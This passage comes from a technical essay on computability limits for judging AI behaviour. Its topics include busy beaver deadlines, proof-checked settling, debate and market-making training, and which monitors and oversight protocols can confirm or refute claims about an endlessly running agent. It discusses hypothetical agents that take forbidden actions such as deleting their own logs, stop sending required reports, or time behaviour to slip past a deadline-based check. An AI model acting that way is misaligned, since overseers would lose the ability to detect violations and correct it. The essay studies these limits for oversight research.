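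Some individual values can still be proved. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that S(5) = 47,176,870. A judge who knows this number can settle whether any given five-state machine halts in only 26 rounds of the halving game.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. People then had the right deadline but no proof that it was right, because a machine that was still running might stop later. Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. The proof came in 2024, written so that the proof-checking program Coq (now called Rocq) could verify it.

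A five-state machine has ten table entries with 21 options each, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, such machines. Blanchard and colleagues filled in an entry only when a machine first needed it, so machines that differed only in unused entries counted as one. This left 181,385,789 machines. A computer can settle the ones that halt by running them until they do.

Programs called deciders did most of the work on the others. Nearly all of them look for a set of configurations, where a configuration is the machine's state, tape contents and head position at one moment. The set must include the starting configuration and no halting one, and no step may lead out of it. A machine with such a set runs forever. For example, suppose that whenever a machine in state A reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in A. The configurations in which it is in state A, with only 0s under the head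 and to its right, form a suitable set.

No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One, called Skelet #1, enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. The deadline followed from the collaborators' proofs that every other machine runs forever, and nobody could have established it by waiting.

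A variant described in BusyBeaverWiki's *Beeping Busy Beaver* matches the alarm example. A machine beeps whenever it enters a chosen state, and BBB(n) is the latest step at which any n-state machine beeps for the last time, not counting machines that beep forever. For four states the value is 32,779,478, compared with 107 for ordinary halting. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin *TMBR* (2026), John Carrino finished proving the four-state value in Coq in August 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. So if we know that a four-state machine beeps only finitely often, the parity of its beep count is final by step 32,779,478.

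BBB(n) eventually outgrows every function that a program with a halting oracle can compute. Such a program can find the last beep of any one machine that stops beeping, by checking after each beep whether another will follow. But a deadline for all n-state machines also depends on which of them stop beeping, and that is a Σ2 question.

### Six states in 2026

The value of S(6) is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki lists 1,458,704 undecided six-state machines in May 2023, 999 at the end of August 2026 and 608 on 30 October 2026. The later lists count equivalent machines only once. Its September 2026 bulletin attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

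Even the exact value would be useless as a deadline. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, one six-state machine halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of exponents made of eight 10s, 10↑↑10↑↑8 is a tower of 10↑↑8 10s, and the full expression is a tower of 10↑↑10↑↑8 10s. The halving game doesn't help, because taking a logarithm removes only about one level from the tower.

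Contributors have run every undecided machine for at least 10¹³ steps. Whether one of these machines, Antihydra, halts depends on the answer to a problem like Collatz's, which asks what happens when we apply a simple arithmetical rule to a number repeatedly. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never halts, but nobody has proved it. For these machines, a long run without halting is weak evidence that they never will. In August 2026, one contributor simulated four previously undecided machines until they halted.

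### How often a deadline is wrong

A judge might accept infinitely many errors if they were rare enough. In one sense they can be. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that their fast method settles halting for a share of n-state programs that approaches 100% as n grows.

The method is to run the program for n steps. It works because the tape in this model has a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves off that end, the program crashes, which counts as not halting. As long as a program keeps entering new states, each step uses a new table entry. Across all programs, half of these entries move the head left and half move it right, so the head behaves like a random walk. Half of all programs crash on the first step, and for large n about another eighth crash on the third. A random walk returns to its starting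 point with probability 1, so almost every program eventually crashes, and almost every large program does so before it repeats a state.

The same method answers the Σ2 question of whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs, again for almost all programs. No guess function settles that question in general, so we learn more from the result about the sample than about the question. The proof fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, as in the busy beaver problem. Hamkins and Miasnikov could then settle only a fixed share of programs, such as the 13.5% or so whose tables contain no instruction to halt, and they left open whether any method can settle a majority. They also point out that almost all C++ programs do nothing if we count every text with a syntax error as a program that does nothing.

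In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay compute, for any k, a deadline T such that a program of N bits still running at T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. This probability is not the share of such programs that eventually halt. If it were, we could set k = N and make that share smaller than 2⁻ᴺ. Since there are only 2ᴺ programs of N bits, no program still running at T would ever halt, and the halting problem would be decidable.

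Calude and Stay avoid the contradiction by assuming a computable probability distribution over running times and drawing a time from it as well as a program. The error is then at most the probability of drawing a time later than the deadline T. With one distribution they propose, a deadline of 20 steps plus a constant that depends on the machine model brings the error below one in a million, however long the program is. The deadline is this short because of the assumed distribution, so it is not evidence of how long real programs run.

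They defend the assumption by showing that late halting times are rare among numbers. An N-bit program that halts also describes its own halting time in about N bits, and few large numbers have such short descriptions. This is correct, but a program doesn't halt at a randomly chosen number. The five-state champion halts at one particular step, even if that number is unusual.

Measured deadlines also differ widely between machine models. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* reports running every program of up to 84 bits in one simple language for up to 100 instructions, then proving that all those still running would never halt. The table of a five-state Turing machine takes only about 44 bits to write down, yet the deadline for those machines is over 47 million steps.

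### When an opponent chooses the input

A low average error does not protect the judge against an opponent who can choose the input. If the judge uses a computable deadline d for the halting problem, Kleene's recursion theorem gives a program x that computes d(x), counts that many further steps and then halts. The judge wrongly rules at step d(x) that x runs forever. The opponent can produce as many more counterexamples as it wants by adding unused instructions to x. In the alarm example, the opponent would build a monitor that stays silent until the deadline has passed and then raises an alarm.

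The judge could draw the deadline at random, but if a program can compute the probabilities, so can x. Then x can find a step that the deadline has at most a 1% chance of exceeding and halt after that step, so the judge is wrong at least 99% of the time. A deadline would be safe from this attack only if x could not compute or outlast it.

### Proving that the guess has settled

The judge can instead ask for a proof. Suppose Alice claims that the guess on x has settled by stage s. She submits a proof, in an agreed formal system, of the statement

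for all t ≥ s, g(x,t) = g(x,s).

A program can check each line of such a proof. If the proof passes, the judge gives g(x,s) as a final verdict without waiting. If the proof is too long for the judge to read, Bob can point to a line that doesn't follow from earlier ones, and the judge checks only that line. Ordinary debate can handle this dispute because the proof is finite, even when the computation it describes never ends.

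The closed sets of configurations in the busy beaver work are proofs of this kind, and so are the proofs of many mathematical theorems. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. Running the machine can never show that the hypothesis is true, but a proof of the hypothesis would also prove that the machine runs forever.

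### Settled guesses without proofs

If the question is undecidable, the guess settles on some inputs where the agreed system cannot prove that it has. This assumes that the system proves only true statements and that a program can list its proofs. If the system could prove, for every input, that the guess had settled by a specific stage, a program could find that proof, read off the guess at that stage and so decide the question. Infinitely many inputs must lack such a proof, because a program could store the answers for any finite number of exceptions. A judge who rules only on proofs makes no mistakes on these inputs but never reaches a final verdict.

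The best-known examples come from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. ZF, for example, is a standard set of axioms for set theory that is strong enough for most of mathematics. A machine can be built to list every ZF proof and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the guess "never halts" is correct from the start, but ZF can't prove that the machine never halts.

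Such machines can be small. Yedidia and Aaronson's *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes one with 7,910 states, based on a different statement whose independence has no published proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record had fallen to 215 states by 21 October 2026. The smallest n for which ZF fails to determine S(n) is therefore between 6 and 215, and ZF also fails for every larger n.

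A correct deadline can make up for a missing proof. Given the true value of S(215), Peano arithmetic can prove that the 215-state machine is still running after that many steps, and therefore that it never halts and ZF is consistent. Trusting the deadline is therefore at least as strong an assumption as trusting that ZF is consistent.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) applies a related theorem of Gregory Chaitin's to AI systems. An instance x records an input, the system's output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Hasan proves that, for every large enough n, a sound formal system can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

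Suppose the system could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that some particular string x has no description shorter than n bits. A short program could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement for a given n, then print x. That program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to specify n. For large n this total is less than n, so x has a description shorter than n bits, and the system has proved something false.

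Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant instance above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the proof shows only that the verifier can't prove an instance is that complex. Suppose the policy requires a car to keep at least a minimum distance from the car ahead, and x records the actual and minimum distances. A verifier can certify compliance by comparing the two numbers, however complex the rest of x is. The corollary is therefore false for policies that a program can check. If no program can list the compliant instances, the earlier search argument shows that some of them lack proofs, and that argument doesn't depend on complexity.

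Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each instance. This saves the verifier from searching, but a proof can be attached only if the system contains one, so the limit stays the same.

As we saw, a search for ever shorter programs that print x eventually reaches x's Kolmogorov complexity. To prove that the search has settled at v bits, Alice must prove that no program shorter than v bits prints x. By Chaitin's theorem, there is a constant c such that the system never proves that any string has complexity above c. She can therefore succeed only if v is at most c + 1, and only finitely many strings have programs that short. So for all but finitely many strings, the search settles but the system contains no proof that it has.

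### What the judge has to trust

The judge must fix the axioms before the debate. If Alice could add her own, she could add the statement that the guess has settled. Contributors to the six-state search also try to limit what they assume. In September 2026 they formalised the status of one machine without new axioms, by finding an argument that avoids the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, a deep result in number theory.

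The judge also relies on the checking program and on a correct translation of the question into formal language. Brady's 1983 proof of S(4) = 107 depended on his reading printouts until it was "determined to the author's satisfaction" that the remaining machines would never stop. Coq has since confirmed the result. bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* reports that the five-state Coq proof takes about ten hours to check on a laptop. BusyBeaverWiki records that contributors had also translated it into Lean by 25 July 2026, so a bug would now have to affect both checkers to hide an error in the proof.

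The judge doesn't have to trust whoever found the proof. For example, according to BusyBeaverWiki, a contributor used Rocq in November 2026 to confirm the Lean proofs that AI had helped find for 22 machines with two states and five symbols.

The judge needs the axioms only to be consistent and strong enough to verify any finite computation. Suppose they prove that the guess never changes after stage s, but it does change at some later stage t. Then they also prove that g(x,t) differs from g(x,s), since checking this takes only a finite computation, and so they are inconsistent. Consistent axioms of this strength therefore never prove a false claim that a guess has settled. If Alice's proof passes and Bob later shows a change, he has found an inconsistency in the axioms or a mistake in the checking or translation.

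The consistency of a proof system is itself a Π1 claim, namely that the system has no proof of 0 = 1. Someone who guesses "consistent" until such a proof turns up will change their mind at most once, but no amount of searching can confirm the guess. A judge who accepts proofs therefore makes a single convergence commitment, about the proof system, instead of a separate one for each question.

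## When the judge's standard is learned or still moving

So far, the debaters have known exactly how the judge rules, whether the judge checks a stage, a counter or a proof. AI systems in training usually have to work out the judge's standard from the verdicts they receive. They may eventually answer correctly every time, but it can be hard to tell when they have made their last mistake. The judge's opinion may also keep changing, which matters if the question is what the judge would believe after hearing every argument.

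### Learning what the judge accepts

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model training as a series of rounds:

1. The environment poses a yes-or-no question.
2. Alice proposes an answer.
3. Alice and Bob take turns presenting arguments, n each, from a finite stock.
4. The judge gives a verdict based on the question and the arguments.

The debaters know a class V of possible judges but not which of them they face. For every judge in V, each question has exactly one answer that Alice can get accepted whatever Bob replies. This counts as the true answer, and Alice makes a mistake whenever she proposes the other one. The debaters see only the verdict, which can be wrong if they chose their arguments badly, so they can't count their mistakes directly.

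Suppose first that Alice and Bob cooperate, choosing the answer and all the arguments together so as to learn as much as possible. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension of V as the largest number of mistakes that the environment can force on them. Imagine a tree that lists the environment's next verdict and question for every move the debaters could make, so that each path is one possible history. On each path, we consider the judges in V that would have given all those verdicts, and pick the one for which Alice's answers contain the most mistakes. The dimension is then

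sup over trees, min over paths, max over consistent judges (number of mistakes).

Lechner and colleagues proved that this number is exactly the best possible mistake bound for cooperating debaters who don't randomise. The choice of judge comes last because the environment can leave it open until the end, so the debaters have to keep a separate tally of mistakes for every judge they haven't ruled out.

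### Opponents who learn too little

In ordinary debate, Alice and Bob each want to win the verdict. Lechner and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a single question that comes up in every round. Alice has two possible arguments, and one of them is the key argument. If she uses it, the judge gives the true answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the other, the judge adopts whichever answer Bob names. Alice knows neither the true answer nor the key argument, so she has four combinations to choose from:

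| Alice's answer | Alice's argument | If Bob agrees with her | If Bob contradicts her |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | key | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| true | other | Alice wins | Alice loses |
| false | key | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| false | other | Alice wins | Alice loses |

Her best plan is to pick a combination at random, keep it while she wins, and switch to an untried one when she loses. She loses at most once with each combination other than the first in the table, and at most 1.5 times in total on average.

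Now suppose Bob tries to minimise the number of rounds he could lose in the worst case. This gives him no guidance, because an Alice who already knew the key argument would beat him in every round. All his strategies are equally good by this standard, including always agreeing with her. If he does that and she starts with the last combination, which has probability 1/4, she wins every round and is wrong every time. The expected number of mistakes in T rounds is therefore at least T/4. (It is actually about T/3, since she may also reach that combination on her second try.)

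Lechner and colleagues propose judging Bob by his regret instead, which leaves out the rounds he could not have won. To minimise regret, he has to win whenever he can, so he always contradicts Alice. As a result, she soon finds the right combination and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

The number of mistakes is at most Alice's losses plus Bob's regret. Every round has one loser. A round that Alice loses counts towards her losses, and a round that Bob loses but could have won counts towards his regret. In the remaining rounds Bob had no winning reply, so Alice's answer was true.

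The T/4 result is mainly a reason to be wary of worst-case loss as a training goal. A Bob who kept losing by agreeing with Alice could have won those rounds by contradicting her, and most learning methods would train him to do so.

### How many mistakes, and when

Minimising regret doesn't always help. In another example, the judge always gives the true answer to one special question, whatever the debaters argue, but the debaters don't know that answer in advance. Infinitely many other questions all have the answer "no", and each has its own key argument, which Alice has to guess. Cooperating debaters answer "no" to all of these and need only one verdict to learn the answer to the special question, so they make at most one mistake.

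When Alice plays against Bob, she can expect to lose half the rounds if every question is new and has an unknown key argument. Her worst-case regret is therefore at least T/2. She can achieve T/2 even if she tosses a coin whenever the special question comes up and ignores every verdict on it. If the environment asks only the special question, she is then wrong half the time. She could learn the answer without increasing her worst-case regret, but minimizing that regret doesn't require her to.

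The cooperating debaters' single mistake may come in round 1, in round 1,000,000 or never, depending on when the environment first presents the special question. Like a mind-change bound, a mistake bound limits the number of errors but not when the last one occurs.

We can say more if the questions are independent random draws from a fixed source. Suppose a learner makes at most ten mistakes in 1000 rounds. If we pick one of those rounds at random and use the learner as it was then, it has at most a 1% chance of getting a new question from the same source wrong. But it could still get a rare and important question wrong.

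### When some verdicts are wrong

Human judges make errors, and a few errors can cause many mistakes. Suppose there is one question and 4d possible arguments. Either the true answer is "no" and the judge always says "no", or the true answer is "yes" and the judge says "yes" whenever either debater uses one particular argument. Cooperating debaters can test two arguments per round, so testing all of them takes 2d rounds. If the debaters alternate between the two answers while testing, they make at most d mistakes. The debate learning dimension is also d.

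If up to k verdicts may be wrong, the debaters can't rule out an argument until it has failed k + 1 times. The tests then take 2d(k + 1) rounds, during which both answers remain possible, so the environment can force (k + 1)d mistakes on debaters who don't randomise. For d = 10, allowing up to five wrong verdicts raises the number of forced mistakes from 10 to 60.

Lechner and colleagues proved that mistakes in this example still grow in proportion to kd when the learner randomises. They also gave a randomised method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any class of dimension d. It runs 4k copies of the best learner, answers by majority vote and gives each verdict to one copy chosen at random, so at most k copies ever receive a wrong one.

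In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answers apart from some errors, and its error rate can approach the rate of those errors. Debate can do worse. In another of their examples, the debaters get a correct verdict with probability 3/4 on each new question, whatever they argue. If errors then make a third of all verdicts wrong, the share of correct verdicts falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then contain no information, and the debaters are wrong half the time.

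### What repeated play converges to

Earlier theories of learning in debate used a simpler model, in which the debaters repeatedly play the same game with fixed payoffs. Each debater uses a method with low regret, meaning that it earns almost as much as the best single argument would have earned in hindsight. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives such a method for games with N possible arguments. Leaving out a constant factor, its regret after T rounds is at most about √(T log N). If arguments are strings of 1000 bits and T is a million, this bound is about 26,000, or 0.026 per round.

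The method needs an oracle that takes the opponent's past moves, adds random noise to the payoffs and finds the best argument in a single step. This is a strong assumption, since finding good arguments is much of what makes debate hard.

In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) consider games in which r of the N arguments are better than all the others, whatever the opponent does. Their method finds arguments from this hidden set, and its swap regret over T rounds grows as √(T r³ log r), however large N is. Swap regret measures what a player could have gained by consistently replacing each argument with some other one. The assumption suits properties such as being grammatical, their own example, but false arguments can be grammatical too.

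If both players have low regret in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) states that after T rounds, the averages are within Reg(T)/T of an equilibrium, where Reg(T) is the two players' combined regret. With this bound, we know in advance how many rounds are enough. But the bound applies only to the averages, and the equilibrium favours the truth only if the judge's rules do.

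The debaters' round-to-round strategies may never settle. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, proved this for a broad class of learning methods with the best possible regret, in games where each player has two options and must randomise at equilibrium.

Other methods do settle, but may take a very long time. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) studies a popular method whose strategies always converge when each player can see the other's exact probabilities. It shows that for any small δ, there is a two-by-two game in which the strategies are still far from equilibrium after 1/δ rounds. Someone who knows only the size of the game therefore can't name a round by which play will have settled. We can avoid this problem by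 using the strategy from a randomly chosen past round, which amounts to playing the average.

In games more generally, it may be impossible to predict whether learning will reach an equilibrium. In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) built a game in which a standard learning rule, running in continuous time, can simulate any computer program. So no program can always predict whether play will reach a given set of strategies. Their proof doesn't cover zero-sum games such as debate, and they left open whether the result holds for learning in discrete steps.

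All these results assume the judge's standard stays the same. Fiez, Sim and colleagues found in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) that if the payoffs vary in a repeating cycle, even the averages may fail to converge, although the equilibrium never moves.

### The judge's final opinion

For some questions, such as whether a policy is fair, we may have no better standard than what the judge would conclude after hearing all the arguments. The two models in Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* are a market maker, which predicts this conclusion, and a trader, which tries to shift the prediction. They begin with an empty transcript and repeat two steps:

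1. The market maker states the probability that the judge will end up answering "yes".
2. The trader adds the argument that it expects to move this probability furthest.

When the predictions stop changing, or after a set number of steps, the judge reads the transcript and gives an opinion. The market maker's penalty depends on how far each prediction was from this opinion, and the trader's reward depends on how far each argument moved the prediction. After training, we keep the market maker and discard the trader.

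The name comes from an analogy with betting. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the judge ends up answering "yes". A trader with an argument that would raise the probability of "yes" to 90% can buy the share, present the argument and make 50 cents on average. If no argument can move the price, the price should already reflect them all. Hubinger adds that the trader must care only about the current step, since otherwise it could earn more by releasing its evidence in small pieces.

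### When that opinion exists

Whether the judge has a final opinion depends on how the judge responds to arguments. Suppose the judge's answer depends only on which arguments it has heard, not on their order. We call a finite set of arguments decisive for an answer if a judge who has heard them all gives that answer, whatever else the judge hears.

- **One answer has a decisive set.** The other answer can't have one, because a judge who had heard both sets would have to give both answers. Any debate that eventually includes every argument settles on the answer with the decisive set. If the judge is a program, the question is limit-computable, since we can guess the judge's opinion after the first s arguments on a fixed list.
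- **Neither answer has a decisive set.** Whatever the judge has heard so far, some further arguments lead to "yes" and others to "no". The debaters can keep reversing the judge forever, even while working through every possible argument, so there is no final opinion to predict.

It can be very hard to tell which case we are in. Take a judge who counts the alarms that the debaters have pointed out and rules on whether the number is odd. If the program raises finitely many alarms, the complete list is decisive. If it raises infinitely many, the debaters can always add another and reverse the ruling. This judge therefore has a final opinion exactly when the number of alarms is finite, and no guess function settles whether it is.

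With real people, the order of arguments matters. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* suggests that the trader's first message might persuade the judge to adopt an extreme view and read no further. The judge's opinion then has a limit, but a different first message could have led to the opposite limit. Hubinger concedes that a false argument might remain more convincing than any true one, even after the judge has heard every counterargument.

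Even when the final opinion always exists and is correct, no market maker can predict it for every question. For example, a judge might start out believing that a program runs forever and change that opinion only when someone points to the step at which the program halts. A trained market maker is a program that always answers, so if it could always predict this judge's final opinion, it would solve the halting problem.

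### If arguments keep reversing the judge

Suppose the judge always believes the latest argument and the procedure lasts ten rounds. The trader can use the last argument to push the judge either way, and it earns more from the answer the market maker thinks less likely, so the market maker can do no better than predict 1/2. A prediction of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean the judge will end up undecided. Another commenter notes more generally that if some argument can always change the judge's answer, the two models may have no stable pair of strategies unless they randomise.

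Predictions can also be stable because false answers support each other. Hubinger suggests letting the trader cite the market maker's answers to other questions, so the judge only has to check one small step. But a commenter points out that "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8" would then justify each other. Each step is valid, but the answers need not be true unless the chain ends in something the judge can check directly.

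### Mistaking slow change for convergence

A judge's opinion can converge so slowly that it seems to have settled already. In one commenter's example, the judge estimates how many of a large number of coins landed heads. Each argument reveals one coin, and the judge assumes that half of the rest are heads. With 1000 coins, 700 of them heads, the estimate starts at 500 and moves up or down by 0.5 with each argument. After ten arguments it is still between 495 and 505. If the trader reveals the coins in random order, the estimate rises by an average of 0.2 per argument, so after 500 arguments it is only around 600.

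*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested market making with language models in both roles, so the market maker also acted as the judge. Each run stopped when the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten predictions. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen3 models, and changed by between −1 and +5 points for the GPT and Llama models. These figures measure improvement over the first answer, not whether the opinion had settled. Predictions of 0.46, 0.55 and 0.64 would meet the stopping rule, although they are rising steadily and have just crossed 1/2.

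An approaching deadline can also change the judge's opinion. Chen and colleagues ran debates of up to five rounds with a language model as the judge. In rounds one to four, the judge nearly always chose to continue, and the probabilities it gave the two answers stayed fairly close. They moved apart only in the fifth round, when the judge received a reminder to decide.

Some questions may take the judge much longer to settle than any in the training data. One commenter imagines asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still debate centuries later. Hubinger replies that training should run until the predictions converge, but that how the model would handle a question that takes longer to settle depends on how it generalises.

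Suppose developers discard every training question on which the judge's opinion hasn't converged by round 50. A model that predicts the judge's opinion at round 50 and one that predicts the judge's final opinion will then give the same answers throughout training, and differ only on questions that take longer to converge. The developers can't tell from the training data which model they have, however much of it they collect.

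## Which questions about AI behaviour fall into which class

People who oversee an AI agent that runs without end may want to know whether it will ever take a forbidden action, such as deleting its own logs, or whether it will keep sending required reports. Each of these questions belongs to a class in the arithmetical hierarchy, and that class determines what a log of the agent's behaviour can confirm or refute.

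### Four questions about an endless run

Let V(t) mean that the agent takes a forbidden action at step t, and C(t) that it complies with a duty at step t, such as sending a report. Suppose a program can check both by running the agent for t steps.

| Question | Formula | Class | Can a log confirm it? | Can a log refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it ever take a forbidden action? | ∃t V(t) | Σ1 | Yes, with one such action | No |
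| Does it never take one? | ∀t ¬V(t) | Π1 | No | Yes, with one such action |
| Does it eventually stop taking them for good? | ∃s ∀t ≥ s ¬V(t) | Σ2 | No | No |
| Does it comply infinitely often? | ∀s ∃t ≥ s C(t) | Π2 | No | No |

A log can't settle either of the last two questions, because whatever the agent has done so far, it could do the same at every later step or never again. A proof about the agent's program can sometimes settle them.

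The formulas show that each question belongs to its class. To show that none of them belongs any lower, we build an agent whose behaviour reveals the answer to an arbitrary question of the same class:

- **Σ1 and Π1:** The agent runs a program p and takes a forbidden action if p halts.
- **Σ2:** Every Σ2 question asks whether there is a u such that Q(u,v) holds for all v, where a program can check Q. The agent tests u = 0 against v = 0, 1, 2 and so on. When a test fails, it takes one forbidden action and moves on to the next u. The forbidden actions stop for good exactly when some u passes every test.
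- **Π2:** Every Π2 question asks whether each u has a v such that Q(u,v) holds. The agent looks for a v that suits u = 0, sends a report when it finds one, and moves on to the next u. It sends infinitely many reports exactly when every u has a suitable v.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves matching results for a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. Deciding whether the program never performs the forbidden operation is as hard as any Π1 question, and deciding whether it answers every request is as hard as any Π2 question.

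These placements depend on being able to recognise a forbidden action when it happens. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call an agent unsafe if it ever asks to run a program that computes the same function as some dangerous program. If the dangerous program always halts, the agent is unsafe when there is a step at which it requests a program that, for every input, gives the same output as the dangerous program after some running time. This is a Σ3 statement, and a log showing the requested program's text may not be enough to confirm it. A debate about it needs three moves: Alice names the step, Bob names an input on which he expects the outputs to differ, and Alice names a running time by which both programs have halted with the same output.

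### What a monitor can check

Runtime verification uses a second program, called a monitor, to read a system's log as it grows and report a verdict as soon as the log determines one. A requirement is a safety property if every violation can be proved from a finite log, and a co-safety property if every success can.

No finite log can confirm or refute the requirement "every request is eventually answered". Suppose requests arrive at steps 10, 20 and 30, and the agent answers the first two at steps 12 and 27. At step 500 the third is still waiting. The log doesn't refute the requirement, because the agent may still answer at step 501. If it does, the log still doesn't confirm the requirement, because the agent may ignore the next request forever.

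"Every request is answered within 100 steps" is a safety property. A monitor can report a violation once a request has gone unanswered for 100 steps, but it can never confirm that the requirement holds while new requests may still arrive. Changing "eventually" to "within b steps" therefore moves the question from Π2 to Π1.

The question must specify the limit b. An agent that takes n steps to answer its nth request answers every request but eventually exceeds any fixed limit. If we ask only whether some limit exists, the question becomes Σ2, and again no log can settle it. As with other Σ2 questions, Alice could defend a "yes" by trying b = 1, 2, 3, … in turn, but the judge can't tell when she has reached a limit that will hold.

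A similar commitment lowers the other second-level questions to the first level. Suppose a reliable source promises that any pause longer than b steps is permanent. The forbidden actions have then stopped for good exactly when the log contains a pause longer than b steps, so that question drops from Σ2 to Σ1. "Complies infinitely often" drops from Π2 to Π1, because one such pause in the reports refutes it. The log can also show that the promise was false. If b is 500 and the agent takes forbidden actions at steps 3, 40 and 1000, the judge rules at step 541 that they have stopped, and the action at step 1000 contradicts the promise.

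The judge needs a rate bound to decide the two first-level questions. A rate bound is a guarantee that the first forbidden action, if there is one, will occur by some step r.

Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules for AI systems to require the program to do something visible, such as publish a signed statement before it acts. One log entry can establish that the program did this, and nothing it does later can undo that. But the program may do anything after publishing the statement, so this advice doesn't help with rules about continuing conduct.

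### Comparing two runs

Some rules concern more than one run. In Pérez-Acle's example of confidentiality, a program receives one of two secret memos and must publish the same report in both cases. This is a Π2 requirement, because every item in one report must eventually appear in the same position in the other. Two different items in the same position prove a leak, but if one run has published an item and the other has not, the second run may only be slow.

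Pérez-Acle tested this on 2.2 million random programs by comparing what each program's two runs had published after a fixed number of steps. From 128 steps on, the test passed no leaking program whose status was known. But it still rejected some compliant programs, up to 0.37% depending on program length. At 4096 steps it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs, all of which published the same endless sequence at different speeds in their two runs.

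Pérez-Acle describes this as the one error that a longer test never removes, but the error depends on the choice of test. A test that rejects a program only when two items in the same position differ would pass all 5,434 programs. It would instead wrongly pass programs that publish in one run and never publish in the other.

### The Oversight-Oracle Barrier

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies the hierarchy to debate and other methods for supervising systems more capable than their overseers. A corrigible agent lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi calls a pair of agent and environment "ever bad" if the agent has a positive probability of ever violating corrigibility. Because of the halting problem, no program can decide which pairs are ever bad.

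Nayebi's Oversight-Oracle Barrier extends this to agents that can consult an oracle for the transcripts of an oversight protocol. If the set of transcripts is at level Σk, no program with the same oracle can decide whether such agents ever behave badly. The proof is the usual one for the halting problem, with every program given the oracle.

Nayebi concludes that no oversight protocol of finite power can certify safety for all time. This holds when the agents have the same oracle as their overseers. If the agents are ordinary programs and a program can recognise a violation, then whether an agent ever commits one is a Σ1 question, which an overseer with a halting oracle could decide.

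The stated level is also wrong. Nayebi places "ever bad" at Π(k+1), but the formula in the proof describes the pairs that are never bad, meaning that for all t, no permitted run of length t contains a violation. So "never bad" is at Π(k+1), and "ever bad" is at Σ(k+1). The case with no oracle, where k is 0, confirms this. The published level would make "ever bad" a Π1 question, but it is also a Σ1 question, since one run can establish a violation. A question in both classes is decidable, which would contradict Nayebi's own proof that "ever bad" is undecidable. That proof doesn't use the stated level, so it still holds.

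Nayebi places debate and amplification at the lowest level because a program that replays any of their transcripts always finishes. This is right for the debates of Irving and colleagues, whose length limits also let a program decide who can win. But a debate with easily checked transcripts can also settle questions above that level. In the stage-naming game, the transcript is two numbers, yet with perfect debaters the winner reveals the answer to a Σ2 question.

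Prover-estimator debate appears one level higher, at Σ1, because Nayebi allows the replay to include a query about whether some program halts. The protocol described earlier has no such query and always ends after a fixed number of levels, so it belongs at the same level as ordinary debate. The barrier covers both levels, so its conclusion holds either way.

### Safety over a finite horizon

Nayebi avoids the barrier by considering only the first H steps, where H is at most polynomial in the length of the agent's and environment's descriptions. An agent counts as safe if its probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. According to Nayebi, a randomised program can decide this in polynomial time. It runs the agent many times, adds noise to each result for privacy, and declares the agent safe if the average is below 1/4.

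With enough runs, this test would usually pass an agent that violates the rules 10% of the time, so it doesn't decide whether the probability of a violation is zero. It can be made to distinguish agents that never violate the rules from agents that usually do.

The claim is unlikely to hold even with a better test. For any logic puzzle with yes-or-no unknowns, we can build an agent that fills in the unknowns at random and takes a forbidden action exactly when its guess solves the puzzle. Its probability of a violation is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast randomised test for zero probability would therefore give us a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

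Sampling still works if we can tolerate a small risk. If an agent violates the rules in at least one run in a thousand, 4,603 independent runs have at least a 99% chance of including a violation.

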